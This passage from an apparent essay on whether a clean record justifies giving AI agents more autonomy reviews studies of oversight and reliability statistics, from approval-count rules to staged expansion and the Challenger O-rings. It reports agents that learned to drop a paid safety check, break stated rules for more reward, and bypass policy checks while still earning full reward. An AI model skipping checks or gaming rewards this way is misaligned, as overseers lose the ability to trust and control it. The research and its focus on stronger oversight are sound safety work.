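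*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports the most striking loss of a check. Two agents play a game in which each has a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up the chance of a small reward, and it can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their most valuable safe option. A program called GEPA had the model read scored records of its own runs and rewrite its instructions. The model's weights did not change, so this is closer to writing stored lessons than to reinforcement learning.

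With the new instructions, the model Muse Spark 1.1 raised its team success from 22% to 100% and cut its use of the paid query from 51% to 0.3%. In the original game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. GEPA produced three sets of instructions for Muse, each with a rule to avoid that option and take the next best. Malenfant then changed the game but kept the instructions the same.

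| Model and instructions | Queries in the original game | Success in the original game | Success with the pattern removed | Success with the pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, before | 51% | 22% | 89% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1, after | 0.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after, one set | nearly all | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after, two other sets | almost none | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |

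The changed games were not harder, since Muse did well in them with its old instructions. No one could tell from the scores in the original game which Opus instructions kept the check and which dropped it.

Dropping the query was reasonable while the pattern held, because the query had a drawback and revealed nothing the visible values didn't already show, but it became a mistake when conditions changed. The experiment is therefore evidence about records that stop applying, and it doesn't show what happens when failures are rare. To prevent the mistake, Malenfant optimised the instructions on sets of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so that no visible pattern could replace the query. Across five models, agents following the resulting instructions kept using the query when the pattern changed.

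An agent can learn a pattern that has exceptions. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning chose a tool because of irrelevant wording in the prompt. The effect largely disappeared when the wording matched the task in fewer than about 80% of training examples.

### Scoring the action instead of the result

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model on tasks where it could score higher by breaking a stated rule. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs with a limited number of outside requests, and exceeding the limit let it do more real work. Before training, it finished the task within the rules in 73% of attempts. After training that rewarded the amount of work done, that rate fell to 25%. When the training also penalized any violation, the rate rose to 92%.

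Even when only a quarter of the training tasks had a profitable violation, after 128 updates the agent committed such violations in 98% of attempts at the restricted task.

Shen also calculates that the penalty must exceed the difference in reward between the best run that breaks the rule and the best run that keeps it. For the skipped backup that difference is 1 point, so a penalty of 2 on every run without a backup would be enough, even with a cap of 10. A penalty that applies only when the database is lost must exceed 10,000. Penalising the shortcut itself also exposes the agent to the penalty in every batch. For this to work, the developer has to know in advance which action is dangerous and be able to detect it.

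Another way to avoid rewarding luck is to score each action by what the agent knew when it took it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an object hidden under one of four cups. After the agent has lifted two cups without finding the object, a guess has an even chance of being right, and a reward for correct answers gives a lucky guess full credit. The paper's simulator instead calculates which answers are still consistent with the evidence. It gives a guess at this point a score of about −7, whether right or wrong, and lifting another cup a score close to 0.

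In three models trained this way, the share of answers given too early fell from between 76% and 87% to between 44% and 46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across three sets of tasks. Training on final answers alone lowered accuracy by 1 or 5 points, depending on the method, though the drop does not prove that those agents guessed sooner. This kind of scoring removes outcome bias from training, but it needs a simulator that can calculate the exact probabilities.

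### When training adds checks

Outcome training can also make an agent more careful. Mehta and Chen trained copies of one model on different kinds of work. The copy trained on programming earned a reward only if its code passed every hidden test. On one set of programming problems, the share of attempts in which it wrote its own test or scratch file rose from 14% to 33%. Errors were common enough to make extra testing worthwhile, and the agent lost rewards for them during training. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning made an agent more likely to read back and check what it had written.

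Results from two other copies of the model suggest that the effect of training depends on what the reward counts. Mehta and Chen tested both on office tasks that prohibited certain actions. One copy had trained on questions about documents, with no penalty for breaking such rules. The share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, though it also completed more of the work, which may have given it more opportunities to break them. The other copy had trained on simulated office work, where breaking a rule reduced the reward to zero or below, and its share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. In one task, the original model sent a client a statement without opening the email that contained the company's policy, while the copy trained with penalties opened the inbox first.

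A reward based on the final result can fail to penalize a skipped check. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) cites research in which agents bypassed policy checks and still reached the correct final state. Such a run would receive the full reward, and training would make the agent more likely to skip checks again.

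## How can a clean record be used to decide whether to continue or expand?

A company that runs an AI agent has to decide when the agent may act without asking a person first. One common rule allows this after ten approved actions in a row. Taneja and Weber criticised this rule in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (September 2026), although it is the default in their own company's product. The product intercepts an agent's commands and can hold them for approval. It keeps a separate count for each kind of action on each resource, so an agent might be free to edit a project's documentation but still need approval to merge code. When the reviewer rejects an action, the count for that kind of action on that resource goes back to zero.

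Ten clean trials are weak evidence of safety. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 25.9% on the failure rate, so ten approvals cannot rule out an agent that gets one action in four wrong. The estimated risk for the eleventh action is lower, at 1 in 12 by Laplace's rule of succession.

Taneja and Weber propose that the company first choose the failure rate it can tolerate and then calculate how many approvals in a row would support that rate.

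| Tolerated failure rate | Approvals in a row needed | Average reviewed actions to get there if the agent fails at exactly that rate | The same if it fails a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | 34 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 | 69 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | 174 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,900 | 349 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,000 | about 3,500 |

The last two columns are larger because each rejection restarts the count. Restarting is less strict than it sounds, because it gives the agent unlimited attempts. An agent that fails a quarter of the time has only a 6% chance of getting ten approvals in a row on its first try, but it will reach ten in a row after 67 reviewed actions on average. By then it would have had about 17 rejections, so a company should keep those rejections in its calculation.

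A clean record is harder to use when a person checked every action and the company wants to use that record to justify removing the person. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action 1 time in 50 and the reviewer catches 19 out of 20 of these. Harm then occurs about once in 1,000 actions, and a company that counts only harm will think the agent is 20 times safer than it is. Counting rejections as failures removes most of this error, but still leaves out the mistakes the reviewer missed. A tired reviewer who approves everything will also produce a perfect approval record. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out from the approval record alone how often the agent would fail without review. Having a second person examine a random sample of approved actions would at least show how much the first reviewer misses.

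Even a low failure rate adds up over many actions. At 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions will fail about ten times. At 0.1%, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. To support a 95% chance of no failure in 1,000 actions, the company would need about 58,000 approvals in a row. Few companies will collect that many, so most also have to use other evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

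Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few beliefs that an assessor can defend and assumes the worst about everything else, whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it mainly to self-driving cars but also gives an easier example, a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs.

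The assessor wants to claim that this vehicle fails less than once in 1,000 miles. Its engineers aimed for a stricter goal of no more than once in 10,000 miles. Simulations and checks of the safety systems let the assessor defend a 90% probability that the vehicle meets the engineers' goal. The assessor can't defend any particular view of how that 90% is spread over the failure rates that meet the goal, or how the other 10% is spread over the rates that miss it.

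The method fills these gaps so that a clean record supports the claim as little as possible. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, where a clean record is least likely among the rates that meet the goal. It puts the whole 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean record is most likely among the rates that break the claim. It puts nothing in between, since a vehicle with a rate in that range would miss the goal but still satisfy the claim.

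Suppose the vehicle drives 830 miles without a failure. A vehicle with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 92% chance of doing so, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 44% chance. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044. The first is 95% of the total, so by Bayes' rule the assessor can be at least 95% confident in the claim, however the starting probabilities were really spread over the possible failure rates.

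Without any prior belief, the exact formula behind the rule of three requires 2,995 clean miles for the same claim. But an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs about 5,700, because starting there means treating the vehicle as probably bad. For self-driving cars on public roads, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to claim that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to 69 million for an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and raise it to 476 million for one who is 10% confident.

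The method keeps an assessor from adding unjustified detail to the initial 90% confidence, but that 90% may itself be unjustified. For example, NASA's managers could have started with 90% confidence in their estimate of 1 in 100,000. After 24 safe flights, they would have had 92% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100, nearly all of it from their initial assumption. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineers' goal, however many clean attempts there are, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal.

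When a system first enters service, most of the risk can come from doubt about the design evidence. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) imagine an assessor who is 99% sure that a new system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The remaining 1% of doubt allows a risk of 0.01 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, on the next use. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and proving an even lower rate with the same 99% confidence would barely change the risk. Safe operation does reduce it. For an assessor who is 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, about 1,000 accident-free uses bring the worst-case risk down to 1 in 10,000.

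These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that if the assessor doubts this, a long enough clean record can start to lower the worst-case confidence. Suppose a machine either has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, or fails often but only under some condition that comes and goes over years. A machine of the first kind would complete 100,000 attempts without failure only about once in 22,000 times. A long spell without the dangerous condition would explain such a record better.

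In the examples Salako and Zhao studied, the doubt makes little difference at first, so it matters less for early decisions than for those based on very long records. Their paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also describes an exception. If the system may have no faults, more clean tests cannot undermine confidence, because a faultless system would be certain to pass them.

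### Expanding in stages

Aircraft regulators approve new designs with far less evidence than they would need to guarantee safety over the design's whole service life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that a new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before approval, while all the aircraft of that type may eventually make 100 million to a billion flights. They argue that regulators first need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and the process repeats.

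The argument starts from P, the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failure. The assessor estimates P from evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, before counting any flights. Software without such a fault survives any number of flights, while software with one survives n flights with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is its chance of failing on each flight. The chance of n safe flights is therefore P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ, which never falls below P. Nobody knows q, so the method uses whichever value gives the most pessimistic prediction.

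Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) used this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* to calculate the minimum confidence a clean record gives that the next period will also be free of accidents. That minimum depends only on P and on the length of the next period relative to the record. If P is 90%, 1,000 clean trips give at least 94% confidence of no accident in the next 5,000. The table shows the P needed for different levels of confidence.

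| Length of next period compared with the record | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| One twenty-fifth as long | 1% | 7% | 53% |

A clean record is much better at justifying a short extension than a large expansion. To be confident about a period 100 times as long as the record, the assessor must have had almost all of that confidence before considering the record. For a period one twenty-fifth as long, most of the confidence comes from the record itself.

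A growing fleet uses up its permitted driving faster. Suppose the record supports five times as much driving as the fleet has already done. A fleet of constant size that has run for a year without an accident can run for five more. If the factory has added vehicles at a steady rate all year and keeps doing so, the fleet can run for only about 17 more months. If five vehicles run safely for two years and the factory then starts adding ten a month, the record supports only 10 more months. Adding three a month for the first year of expansion extends that to more than 15 months, so a company can limit its risk by expanding more slowly.

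After a single accident, the argument no longer holds, and the company must find another basis for continuing. The calculation also requires stable conditions. Bishop and colleagues think it suits a vehicle that does one task in a mine or factory and that its owners avoid changing. A car with frequent software updates needs additional evidence that each update has not made it less safe.

Modern driving software is also too complex for anyone to defend a high probability that it has no dangerous faults. Early in testing, strong evidence of a very low failure rate can serve almost as well. Engineers can also add a simple safety monitor that can override the complex software, because they can check the monitor much more thoroughly. A similar monitor could work for an AI agent. Nobody could defend 90% confidence that a language model will never approve a bad refund, but a few lines of code that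 block all refunds above $100 might justify that confidence for those refunds. Smaller refunds would need other evidence.

### Is this the O-ring argument again?

NASA also flew, returned safely and used the return to justify flying again, so a critic could reasonably ask what makes staged expansion different.

One difference is that a staged plan sets a limit in advance on how much further operation the record can support. For the shuttle after 24 safe flights, one more flight was about one twenty-fifth as long as the record. According to the table, anyone with about 7% confidence (P) that the joint had no dangerous fault could be 95% confident that the next flight would be safe, which still allows a 5% risk of killing the crew. Reducing the allowed risk to 1% would have required a P of slightly more than 50%.

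That confidence would have had to come from independent evidence about the design, but by 1986 the damaged seals and the tests of cold backup rings gave reasons to doubt the design.

A staged plan also needs a rule for warning signs. The method counts only accidents as failures unless its users define failure more broadly, but Bishop and colleagues note that monitoring usually covers incidents and near misses too. Strigini (2025) says in workshop slides that people should be reassured by "safe, surprise-free operation under strict monitoring". By that standard, the O-rings' clean record ended on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981.

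A limit set in advance has little effect if a manager under pressure to keep flying can waive it. Marshall imposed a launch constraint after the damage of April 1985, but Mulloy kept waiving it.

A rule that stopped the operation for every surprise would also be unworkable, because complex machines produce surprises all the time and the operation might never run. Engineers have to decide beforehand which surprises matter, and they may choose badly. So the objection applies to plans that rely on a doubtful estimate of P or let managers explain away each new warning sign, but it doesn't refute the reasoning behind staged expansion.

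### Carrying a record over to new conditions

When conditions change, companies often either reuse all of an old record or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a middle course. In their example, a self-driving vehicle has a clean winter record in one city, and the assessor wants to claim that it will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving situations in summer.

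The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season. Difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, according to weather and traffic data, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 clean situations from summer alone, the worst-case confidence in the 1-in-10,000 bound is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean situations from winter raises it to 89.9%, only about as much as 120 more from summer would. Further winter driving adds very little because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

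The method is useful when there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. Challenger's last launch was the opposite case, since nobody could have defended the belief that cold was no worse for the seals. In the winter-to-summer example, the vehicle stays the same, but a company that replaces the model behind its agent would also need evidence that the new model is no worse at the task.

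### Failures that the log leaves out

Many logs record that a system failed without recording how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied what an assessor loses when this detail is missing. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger.

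Leaving the type of failure out of the log makes no difference until a failure occurs. Suppose the assessor had reached 95% confidence before the monitor failed. If the log records only "one failure", a certain number of further successes will appear to be enough to restore that confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, the number needed can be about 1,000 times larger or even infinite.

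The infinite case arises because the assessor's prior beliefs limited only the total failure rate. They allowed for a good monitor that sometimes brakes for no reason but practically never misses a danger. If good monitors behave this way, one missed danger is overwhelming evidence that this monitor is bad, and no later run of successes can outweigh it. An assessor who can show that even the best monitors occasionally fail in both ways avoids this result, though recovery may still take far longer than the assessor would estimate from the coarse log.

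An answer of infinity may mean that the assessor's beliefs were too vague to support any conclusion after a failure, so it doesn't prove that the monitor is hopeless. But the comparison shows that a worst-case calculation can be far too optimistic when the log omits relevant facts. The count of approved agent actions has the same weakness, since it resets to zero whether the agent proposed an unnecessary edit or tried to delete the customer database. If the types of past failures are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

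A log also cannot include kinds of failure that have not happened yet. Seals caused the first loss of a space shuttle, but foam caused the second. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an agent's next session will contain a type of failure that testers have never seen.

Ecologists have a standard way to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. They divide the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. By the same method, if 1,000 test sessions include 80 types of failure that occurred only once, the chance of a new type in the next session is about 8%.

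Developers usually keep checking such a figure and stop testing when it looks low enough. That makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid no matter when they stop. It works like a bet that the chance of a new type has fallen below a chosen threshold. The bet gains a little from each session with nothing new and loses more when a new type appears. Large winnings would be unlikely if the chance were still above the threshold, so they are evidence that it has fallen below.

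Li and colleagues tested this on about 5,000 real sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had grouped into 538 types. The chance of a new type started at about 15% and fell slowly. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%. Using an AI model to label most sessions, with human-style checks on a sample, cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

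A 10% chance still allows a new type of failure in one session in ten. The result also depends on how finely testers divide failures into types, and it gives a formatting mistake the same weight as a deleted database. No amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the tests could do unlimited damage.

Taneja and Weber do not count an agent's record when it comes to the most dangerous actions. Their product recognises 33 kinds of action, and an agent can never earn an exemption from review for 13 of them, including reading credentials and deleting a code repository. Even if an agent had handled such actions well a thousand times, a bad one would be no easier to undo.
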